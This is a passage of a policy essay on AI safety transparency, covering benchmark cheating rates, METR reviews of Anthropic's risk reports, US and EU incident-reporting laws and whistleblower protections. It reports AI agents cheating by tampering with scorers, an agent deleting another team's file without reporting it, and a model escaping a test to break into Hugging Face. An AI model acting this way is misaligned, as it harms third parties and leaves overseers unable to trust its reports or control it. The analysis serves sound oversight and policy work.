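The case for repeated reports is strong, because a single estimate of 0.07% can't show whether the problem is getting better or worse. A second estimate made with the same detector could, even if both were somewhat too high. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its later measurements might not be directly comparable, since its definitions and tools would keep changing. It is reasonable for a company to want better methods. Whenever OpenAI changes its method, it could fairly easily run the old and new ones on the same month of conversations and publish both results.

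Proof is harder to supply than a schedule. OpenAI could let an outside evaluator draw a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, have clinicians grade them without knowing which version of the model had replied, and publish the number of failures before and after the update. Privacy is a serious obstacle, since these are some of the most sensitive conversations people have with a chatbot, but the evaluator could work inside OpenAI's systems and take away only the totals.

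OpenAI had already gone part of the way the day before Adler's essay, when its post of 27 October undertook to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before future releases. If the tests stay the same, readers should be able to compare scores from one model to the next. In a later post, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise a danger that becomes clear only over time. In the company's internal testing, ordinary chats stayed broadly comparable with the summaries in place, and users had no meaningful preference either way. This is useful to check, because a fix that made ChatGPT worse at everything else might not last. But a result about ordinary chats can't update the October 2025 estimates or supply the missing starting rate.

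### The same test for every developer

Although outsiders can't sample a developer's logs, they can run the same test on every company's models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing such results in December 2026. One of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

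OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate of any model. Faisal reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

These figures meet more of the requirements than OpenAI's do. Gray Swan defines the failure, names the model, and gives a denominator. Its rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal mistakes this for a share of scenarios, writing that Astra cheated in 0.8% of them, which is impossible because one scenario out of 25 is 4%. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios, which a customer would want to know. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario.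 The first might be safe for a customer who never gives it that kind of task.

Small differences between the scores don't mean much. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so the gap between Astra's 0.8% and the 1.1% of GPT-6.2 Sol, a related model, probably reflects only a handful of runs. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to explain that way.

The bigger limitation is that Gray Swan wrote the scenarios, so a score of 8% doesn't mean that Gemini 4 Neon cheats on 8% of the jobs customers give it. The scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how many failures customers will encounter.

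Scores can also rise because a developer trained for the test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is hard to rule out for the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but outsiders then have to trust its judgement of what counts as cheating.

The choice of denominator also matters in results from Gray Swan's contests, in which members of the public try to get models to break their rules. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. About 26% of the people (1,179) succeeded at least once. A developer could honestly describe its safeguards with either figure, but the share of people who eventually succeed matters more for a danger where one success is enough to do harm.

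Britain's AI Security Institute is more careful than most about detection errors. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers used a language model to review what other models had done in tests and flag cheating, meaning anything outside the task's permitted scope or against its explicit rules. They revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by checking it against examples of cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor may still miss some, the report presents its results as lower bounds. OpenAI could describe its mental health figures in much the same way if it published a similar check.

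Collections of complaints are at the other extreme. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents in which users said that an AI agent had misbehaved. An automated classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6.0%, as reward hacking and rated 121 as severe. The 6.0% is a share of complaints and not a failure rate like Gray Swan's, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The project says it has not verified the reports. Such a list is useful for finding out what kinds of things go wrong, and it might help a tester choose which scenario to write next.

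### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some of the most serious dangers have no failure rate because the failure has not happened yet. Anthropic addresses these in its risk reports, where it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers three dangers: models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, models that automate research and development, and models that help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades many of its claims in words, such as "very unlikely" for one kind of hidden fault and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" for one kind of harm. Readers can dispute these grades but can't check them as they would a count.

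Three METR reviews in 2026 broadly agreed that the risk was low but that Anthropic had not given good enough evidence for saying so. METR (2026) started with the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small survey because the missing person might have been the one to say yes. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review.

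The review published in October concerned the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason is uncomfortable because developers are trying to increase those capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

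Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The withheld material made the company look worse, as Milgrom's model of selective reporting would predict. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for that reason or because they might have helped attackers, but the public can't tell which.

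The terms of the review also affect how far readers can rely on it. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The reviewers made only small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

For the August report's section on automated research, METR got much more access, including extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the mid-July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set. This time readers can't follow the reasoning very far. METR explained in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic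 had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is plausible and resembles Ding's argument about warnings that spur rivals. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on missing evidence, which is far better than removing evidence without telling readers. It also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders who saw everything might still disagree about the risk, but they would know which evidence they disagreed about.

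Anthropic's August report acknowledged that the company had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Something could have gone wrong in any of those exchanges. To judge the damage, a reader would also need to know how often contractors asked for dangerous help and how often they got it.

### Who publishes on a schedule

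Anthropic's risk reports for February and August 2026 begin a series of judgements rather than failure rates. System cards appear with each major model and often include scores from repeated tests. OpenAI's reports on misbehaving models, which it began publishing in September, describe particular incidents. Adler asked, roughly, for a regular count of a defined failure in ordinary use, made with the same method each time, and none of these publications provides one.

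Gray Swan, an outside evaluator, comes closer because it promises to run each new release on its benchmarks and publish every result. Its tracker has reports on 78 models. It also revises its tests, and one had reached version 2.0 by the start of December, so readers who want to know whether a developer has improved need to check that the scores they compare come from the same version.

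## What regulators can require after a failure

Developers and outside testers published most of the figures discussed so far voluntarily, but the law may require a developer to report a serious failure to the authorities. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. All three laws concentrate on severe harm, and none requires a developer to publish how often its chatbot gets a medicine dose wrong.

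### Who must report what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It places the heaviest duties on frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. Whenever it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The company must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every quarter, to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

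The law leaves the content of these documents largely to the companies. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

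Under a separate duty, all frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The public can't request these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

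Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable for it. At $1 million per violation, it is a weak deterrent. The hypothetical developer from an earlier section, which expected to earn $50 million by launching before a repair, would have to pay 50 penalties to cancel out that gain.

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. That power may matter more than the state's shorter reporting deadline. If the first incident reports contain too little detail, the department could demand more without waiting for the legislature. California's emergency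 office mostly can't do this.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't say how many days that means. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. It is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. The deadline depends on the harm:

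- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights

A signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

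| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before then |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
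| What the public sees | Frameworks, transparency reports, yearly combined information on incidents | Frameworks and transparency reports | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, as far as necessary for dealing with systemic risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

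The European penalty is in a different class. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

### An agent that breaks into another company

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a software company's systems and copies some files. The company spends $3 million on cleanup, and nobody is hurt. This is roughly what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

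*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a critical safety incident shared by California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm. Depending on the category, that means either someone's injury or death, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Our $3 million clean-up is less than 1/300 of that damage threshold.

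The fourth category covers incidents in which a model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, whether or not harm results. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack might meet the conditions on deception and testing, but they considered the risk condition the hardest to satisfy.

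California's officials reached a firmer conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson later added that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That principle is reasonable, since a small office could not keep up with reports of every bug, but it is a much less convincing defence of a threshold that excludes an AI system attacking another company without being told to.

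Arnold and Llerena also point out that the definition is circular, because officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, until they have the details a report would give them. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. A company handling an emergency could send a brief notice first and the full account later.

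New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't apply here, because it covers only incidents that meet the definition. The European code probably covers our agent under serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company could dispute what "serious" means and whether the duty extends to a model it has never released in Europe.

These deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the failure, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. A duty to disclose can also discourage testing, as the theory described earlier predicts. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't escape its reporting duties by doing fewer assessments.

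### A chatbot that reinforces delusions

Suppose a chatbot encourages delusions in 5% of its conversations with users who show signs of psychosis, and 60 of these users need hospital treatment over a year. That is above California's threshold of 50, but the threshold applies to injuries from a single incident, and these come from 60 separate conversations. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. A chatbot that agrees with a deluded user has done none of these things, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require a report.

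The European code comes closer, because it counts serious harm to mental health. After learning that its model was involved, the developer would have 15 days to report a hospital admission, or 10 to report a death. But it may never learn this, because hospitals don't routinely tell AI companies about their patients, and a patient's illness usually has several causes. The developer could measure the 5% failure rate, but that rate doesn't trigger a report by itself.

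Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. This counts only the times a safeguard worked, so it can't show how often the safeguard failed. A rise in referrals could mean that the chatbot had become better at noticing users in danger, or that more users were in danger. In September 2026 the governor also signed a package of laws to protect children from social media and AI chatbots, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

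### Demands under older laws

Regulators can also use powers that aren't specific to AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm before and after release, what they do to protect children, and how they make money from users' engagement. Companies must respond to these orders, but their answers go to the FTC, and the public learns only what the agency decides to publish.

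State attorneys general asked for far more in their letters, but had less power to enforce their requests. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies that the companies would be held responsible for harm to children. In December, 42 wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They asked for independent audits, with auditors free to publish their findings without the company's approval. They also asked the companies to publish timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs, and to notify users who had been exposed to them. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit.

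If the companies had agreed to all of this, outsiders would have had most of what Adler asked OpenAI for. The closest thing OpenAI has published since is its September 2026 disclosure framework, which sets deadlines for telling the public about a model's misbehaviour but not for fixing a chatbot that reinforces delusions.

A regulator's letter has more effect when the company needs something from that regulator. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. At the time, OpenAI needed both offices not to oppose its restructuring plan. The chair of OpenAI's board said the company was committed to addressing their concerns, and in October it reached agreements with both offices that confirmed its safety committee's authority to halt a model's release. Few regulators will have such leverage over a developer, and these two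 won't often have it again.

The Hugging Face attack prompted another letter in August 2026. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked it to preserve eleven categories of records, including any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. They also demanded that it protect staff who reported harmful activities, and asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely.

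A developer that complies with the last request and stops testing whether its models can hack will know less about what they can do, and the dangerous capability will remain. The attorneys general, however, left room for testing to resume under proper control. Their letter could not compel OpenAI to stop, but the request to preserve records had some force, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence relevant to a later lawsuit.

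Two states have done more than send letters. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, mainly over ChatGPT's safety and what the company had told the public about it. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state sued under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, made other claims such as negligence and public nuisance, and sought up to $10,000 per violation. That is much less than SB 53's $1 million, but consumer law may allow many more violations. If a court counted each of 10,000 affected users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $100 million. OpenAI responded that it had put safety measures in place, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

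California has opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In late September, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state could demand records only because it already knew about the incident, which, according to its own emergency office, OpenAI never had to report.

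### The first complaint under SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's framework called for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks, so the accusation could in principle lead to a penalty.

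OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model, which said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk was combined with an ability to act alone over long periods. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 since.

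SB 53 largely asks a developer to follow rules that it wrote itself, and the complaint shows how hard such a duty is to enforce. A company can usually interpret a vague framework to fit what it did, so companies that write precise ones are easier for critics to fault. California could reduce this problem by specifying how detailed a framework must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists that among the choices the state still has to make, and says California also needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

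Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reported. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but audits might at least have given the state a source of information other than the company.

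OpenAI now also wants a stronger law. In August it said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### A regulator that can stop the service

California requires a permit to run driverless cars, but not to release a chatbot. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The DMV had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May.

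The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and changed Waymo's permits to keep its robotaxis off California freeways. It didn't have to wait for 50 casualties or win a lawsuit first. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing, and stays in place until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. Proof that a repair works is the hardest kind of disclosure to get from an AI developer, and SB 53 gives California no comparable power over a chatbot. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway rides in every market.

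Stopping a service can also do harm. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). If passengers switch to cars with human drivers, a ban could lead to more injuries than it prevents. But an average over all roads is weak evidence of how the cars behave around construction crews, and the DMV restricted only freeway driving.

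Such a narrow order would be harder to write for a chatbot. Police can see a driverless car on a freeway, but a regulator would need access to the company's records to check whether a chatbot is still talking to people with delusions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

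### Bills in Congress

Three major federal proposals would give the US government the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating models.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. An early draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national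 rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place, but Transformer reports that the revision contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This could force the developer of a chatbot that reinforces delusions to show its test results before launch. The act would do less about an agent that escapes during testing, as in the Hugging Face attack, which involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

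The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals with that case more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so the software company in our example might recover its $3 million. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

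AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The speed of change is a better argument against writing particular tests into a statute than against giving a regulator power to act on what it learns. The more immediate obstacle is political. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump opposes regulation and that Congress had reached no consensus by mid-September. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

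## Which warnings by employees the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report illegal acts, and an AI model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. An OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack could have warned California, but she might have lost her job for it. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who gave a government body such a warning.

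Suppose an engineer helps run the test environment at a large AI developer in California. She believes an unreleased model could escape from it, although nobody has broken a law yet. She tells her manager, then a government agency, then a journalist, and the company dismisses her. Her chances in court depend on which conversation led to the dismissal, what she said in it, and where she works.

### What a whistleblower law has to settle

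A whistleblower law has to specify who it protects, what they may report and to whom, how sure they must be, what remedies they can get, and who has to prove what. An otherwise strong case can fail on any one of these points.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at companies listed on the stock market. The US Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

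The belief requirement is usually the easiest to meet. Most of these laws require a reasonable belief, so an engineer can be wrong about the model and still be protected.

Proving why a company dismissed someone is harder, because managers rarely write down that they are retaliating. California's SB 53 and the main federal bill, S. 1792, therefore split the burden of proof. The engineer has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Suppose she warns her manager on 1 March and loses her job in a round of 40 layoffs on 1 May. A layoff list from February with her name on it would probably be enough for the company to win, but probably not if someone added her name on 2 March. California has also made it easier to start such a case. Gitau and colleagues note that a 2023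 state law presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can prove otherwise.

### The main laws compared

S. 1792 is only a bill. The other rules in the table are in force.

| Law | Former staff and contractors | What they may report | Whom they may tell | What follows retaliation or obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Contractors no; former staff not clearly | Violations of law | Managers, colleagues able to investigate, government agencies | Damages; penalty of up to $10,000 |
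| SB 53 | Contractors no; former staff not clearly | Violations of SB 53's AI rules; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Managers, certain colleagues, the attorney general, federal authorities | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Both | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
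| US securities Rule 21F-17 | Both | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC | The SEC can penalise a company that obstructs a report |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Both | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | The employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases | Remedies and penalties under national law |
| S. 1792 (bill) | Both | Violations of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model | Managers, agencies, the attorney general, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

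An employee in California who reports a violation and then loses her job can still sue. It is unclear whether the law covers people who first speak up after leaving, because neither California provision expressly protects them.

The exclusion of contractors is a more serious gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and evaluate their safety. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat her as an employee, but she would have to report a problem before knowing whether the law protected her. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, but late amendments narrowed the law.

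### SB 53 and the catastrophe threshold

SB 53 protects warnings about more than illegal acts, but only when they come from "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the definition could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. Our engineer probably qualifies because she helps to contain the model, but a colleague who overhears her and calls the attorney general probably doesn't.

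She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is large enough. Her worry about a model evading its developer's control fits the definition of catastrophic risk that FindLaw reproduces. But the risk must also reach the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a break-in with a $3 million clean-up doesn't qualify. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would also fall short, and that no other state's law sets such a threshold. The threshold is also awkward for an engineer to apply, because she may know a great deal about how a model could get out but very little about how many people it would hurt.

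An employee may be better protected if she reports that her company broke its own commitments. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and forbids them to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the framework says that test environments have no internet connection and an engineer knows that hers does, she can report a violation of law. Labor Code 1102.5 protects any employee who does that, regardless of her job or how many people are in danger. A vague framework makes the law harder to enforce and also gives staff less to report.

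SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the text published by FindLaw, the company must send the whistleblower monthly updates on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

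Anonymity may offer little protection in practice. If only six people know how the test environment works, the company can guess who wrote the report, and LawAI points out that the law doesn't explicitly stop it from trying. The engineer may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest hunch but no test results could therefore follow the procedure correctly, lose her anonymity, and not be protected by this part of the law.

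The Labor Code's existing remedies apply to SB 53, so Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* seems too harsh in criticising the law for lacking a proper set of remedies. A court can issue a temporary order once there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding whether to issue the order, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence, and the order stays in force during an appeal. For someone whose knowledge of a model will be out of date in six months, returning to work quickly may be worth more than damages three years later. The state's own penalty is a much weaker deterrent, since a $10,000 fine is at most 0.002% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

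### The engineer's three conversations

The table below assumes that the engineer reasonably believes what she says. For the New York and EU rows, it also assumes that she works there instead of in California.

| Law | Telling her manager | Telling an agency | Telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Not protected unless she also suspects a violation of law | Same | Not protected |
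| SB 53 | Protected if she is a covered employee and fears a catastrophe | Same, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Not protected |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Protected if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific | Same, but she must usually try to tell her employer first | Not protected |
| Rule 21F-17 | Outside the rule | Covered only for reports to the SEC of possible securities violations | Outside the rule |
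| EU Directive with the AI Act | Protected if she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Same | Protected if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent |
| S. 1792 (bill) | Doubtful before the company has had a chance to respond | Protected if the company is failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Not protected |

Even in California, an employee has to choose the right agency. SB 53 protects a warning about a catastrophic risk only if it goes to the attorney general or a federal authority. It doesn't protect such a warning to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. If she suspects a violation of law, she can tell any government agency.

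New York's law would suit her better. LawAI says the law covers warnings about a significant danger to even one person, so she wouldn't need to predict a catastrophe. But the danger must be to public health or safety, and a model that steals files from a software company may threaten neither. She would have a stronger case if the model could reach a hospital's systems.

The securities rule helps only if the matter involves investors. Suppose the company has told investors that its models can't escape from testing, and the engineer knows that the company's own tests show otherwise. She may have evidence of fraud, and Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede her from telling the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers obstruction before a report as well as punishment after it. But the SEC has to enforce it, and Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*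 (2026) reports that the agency has given such cases less priority under the current administration. The law firm still advises companies to check their contracts against the rule, partly because a later administration could pursue old violations of securities law.

European law comes closest to protecting all three conversations. The EU directive protects reports of breaches of law, as Labor Code 1102.5 does, but the AI Act adds to the breaches people can report by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider that ignores signs that a model could escape may already be breaking the law, although it is again unclear whether this applies to models not released in Europe. The directive also covers breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to.

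The engineer could take her concern to the AI Office, which supervises these models. In November 2025 the office opened an online reporting tool that lets people stay anonymous while they exchange messages with officials, who can then ask, for example, which barrier the model got past. The directive's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began only on 2 August 2026, so whistleblowers had to rely on other laws for the tool's first eight months. That protection probably does little for an engineer with a Californian employment contract, even if the AI Office reads her report.

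If the authorities don't act on an employee's report within the time limit in the EU Whistleblower Directive, usually three months, she may go to the press. She may go sooner if the danger to the public is imminent, or if she has good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up from the official channels. Without one of these reasons, the law would not protect her if she talked to a journalist the day after contacting the AI Office.

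### "Substantial and specific danger"

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill (S. 1792), would cover current and former employees and contractors of almost any company with paid workers, regardless of its computing power or revenue. It would protect reports that a company has broken federal law or has failed "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

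The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees. Courts applying it have looked at how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues stress that courts haven't required a catastrophe. If the engineer says only that powerful models are unpredictable, her warning probably won't meet this standard. She would have a much better case if she had seen the model get past two of three barriers in a week and knew that the same test would resume on Monday.

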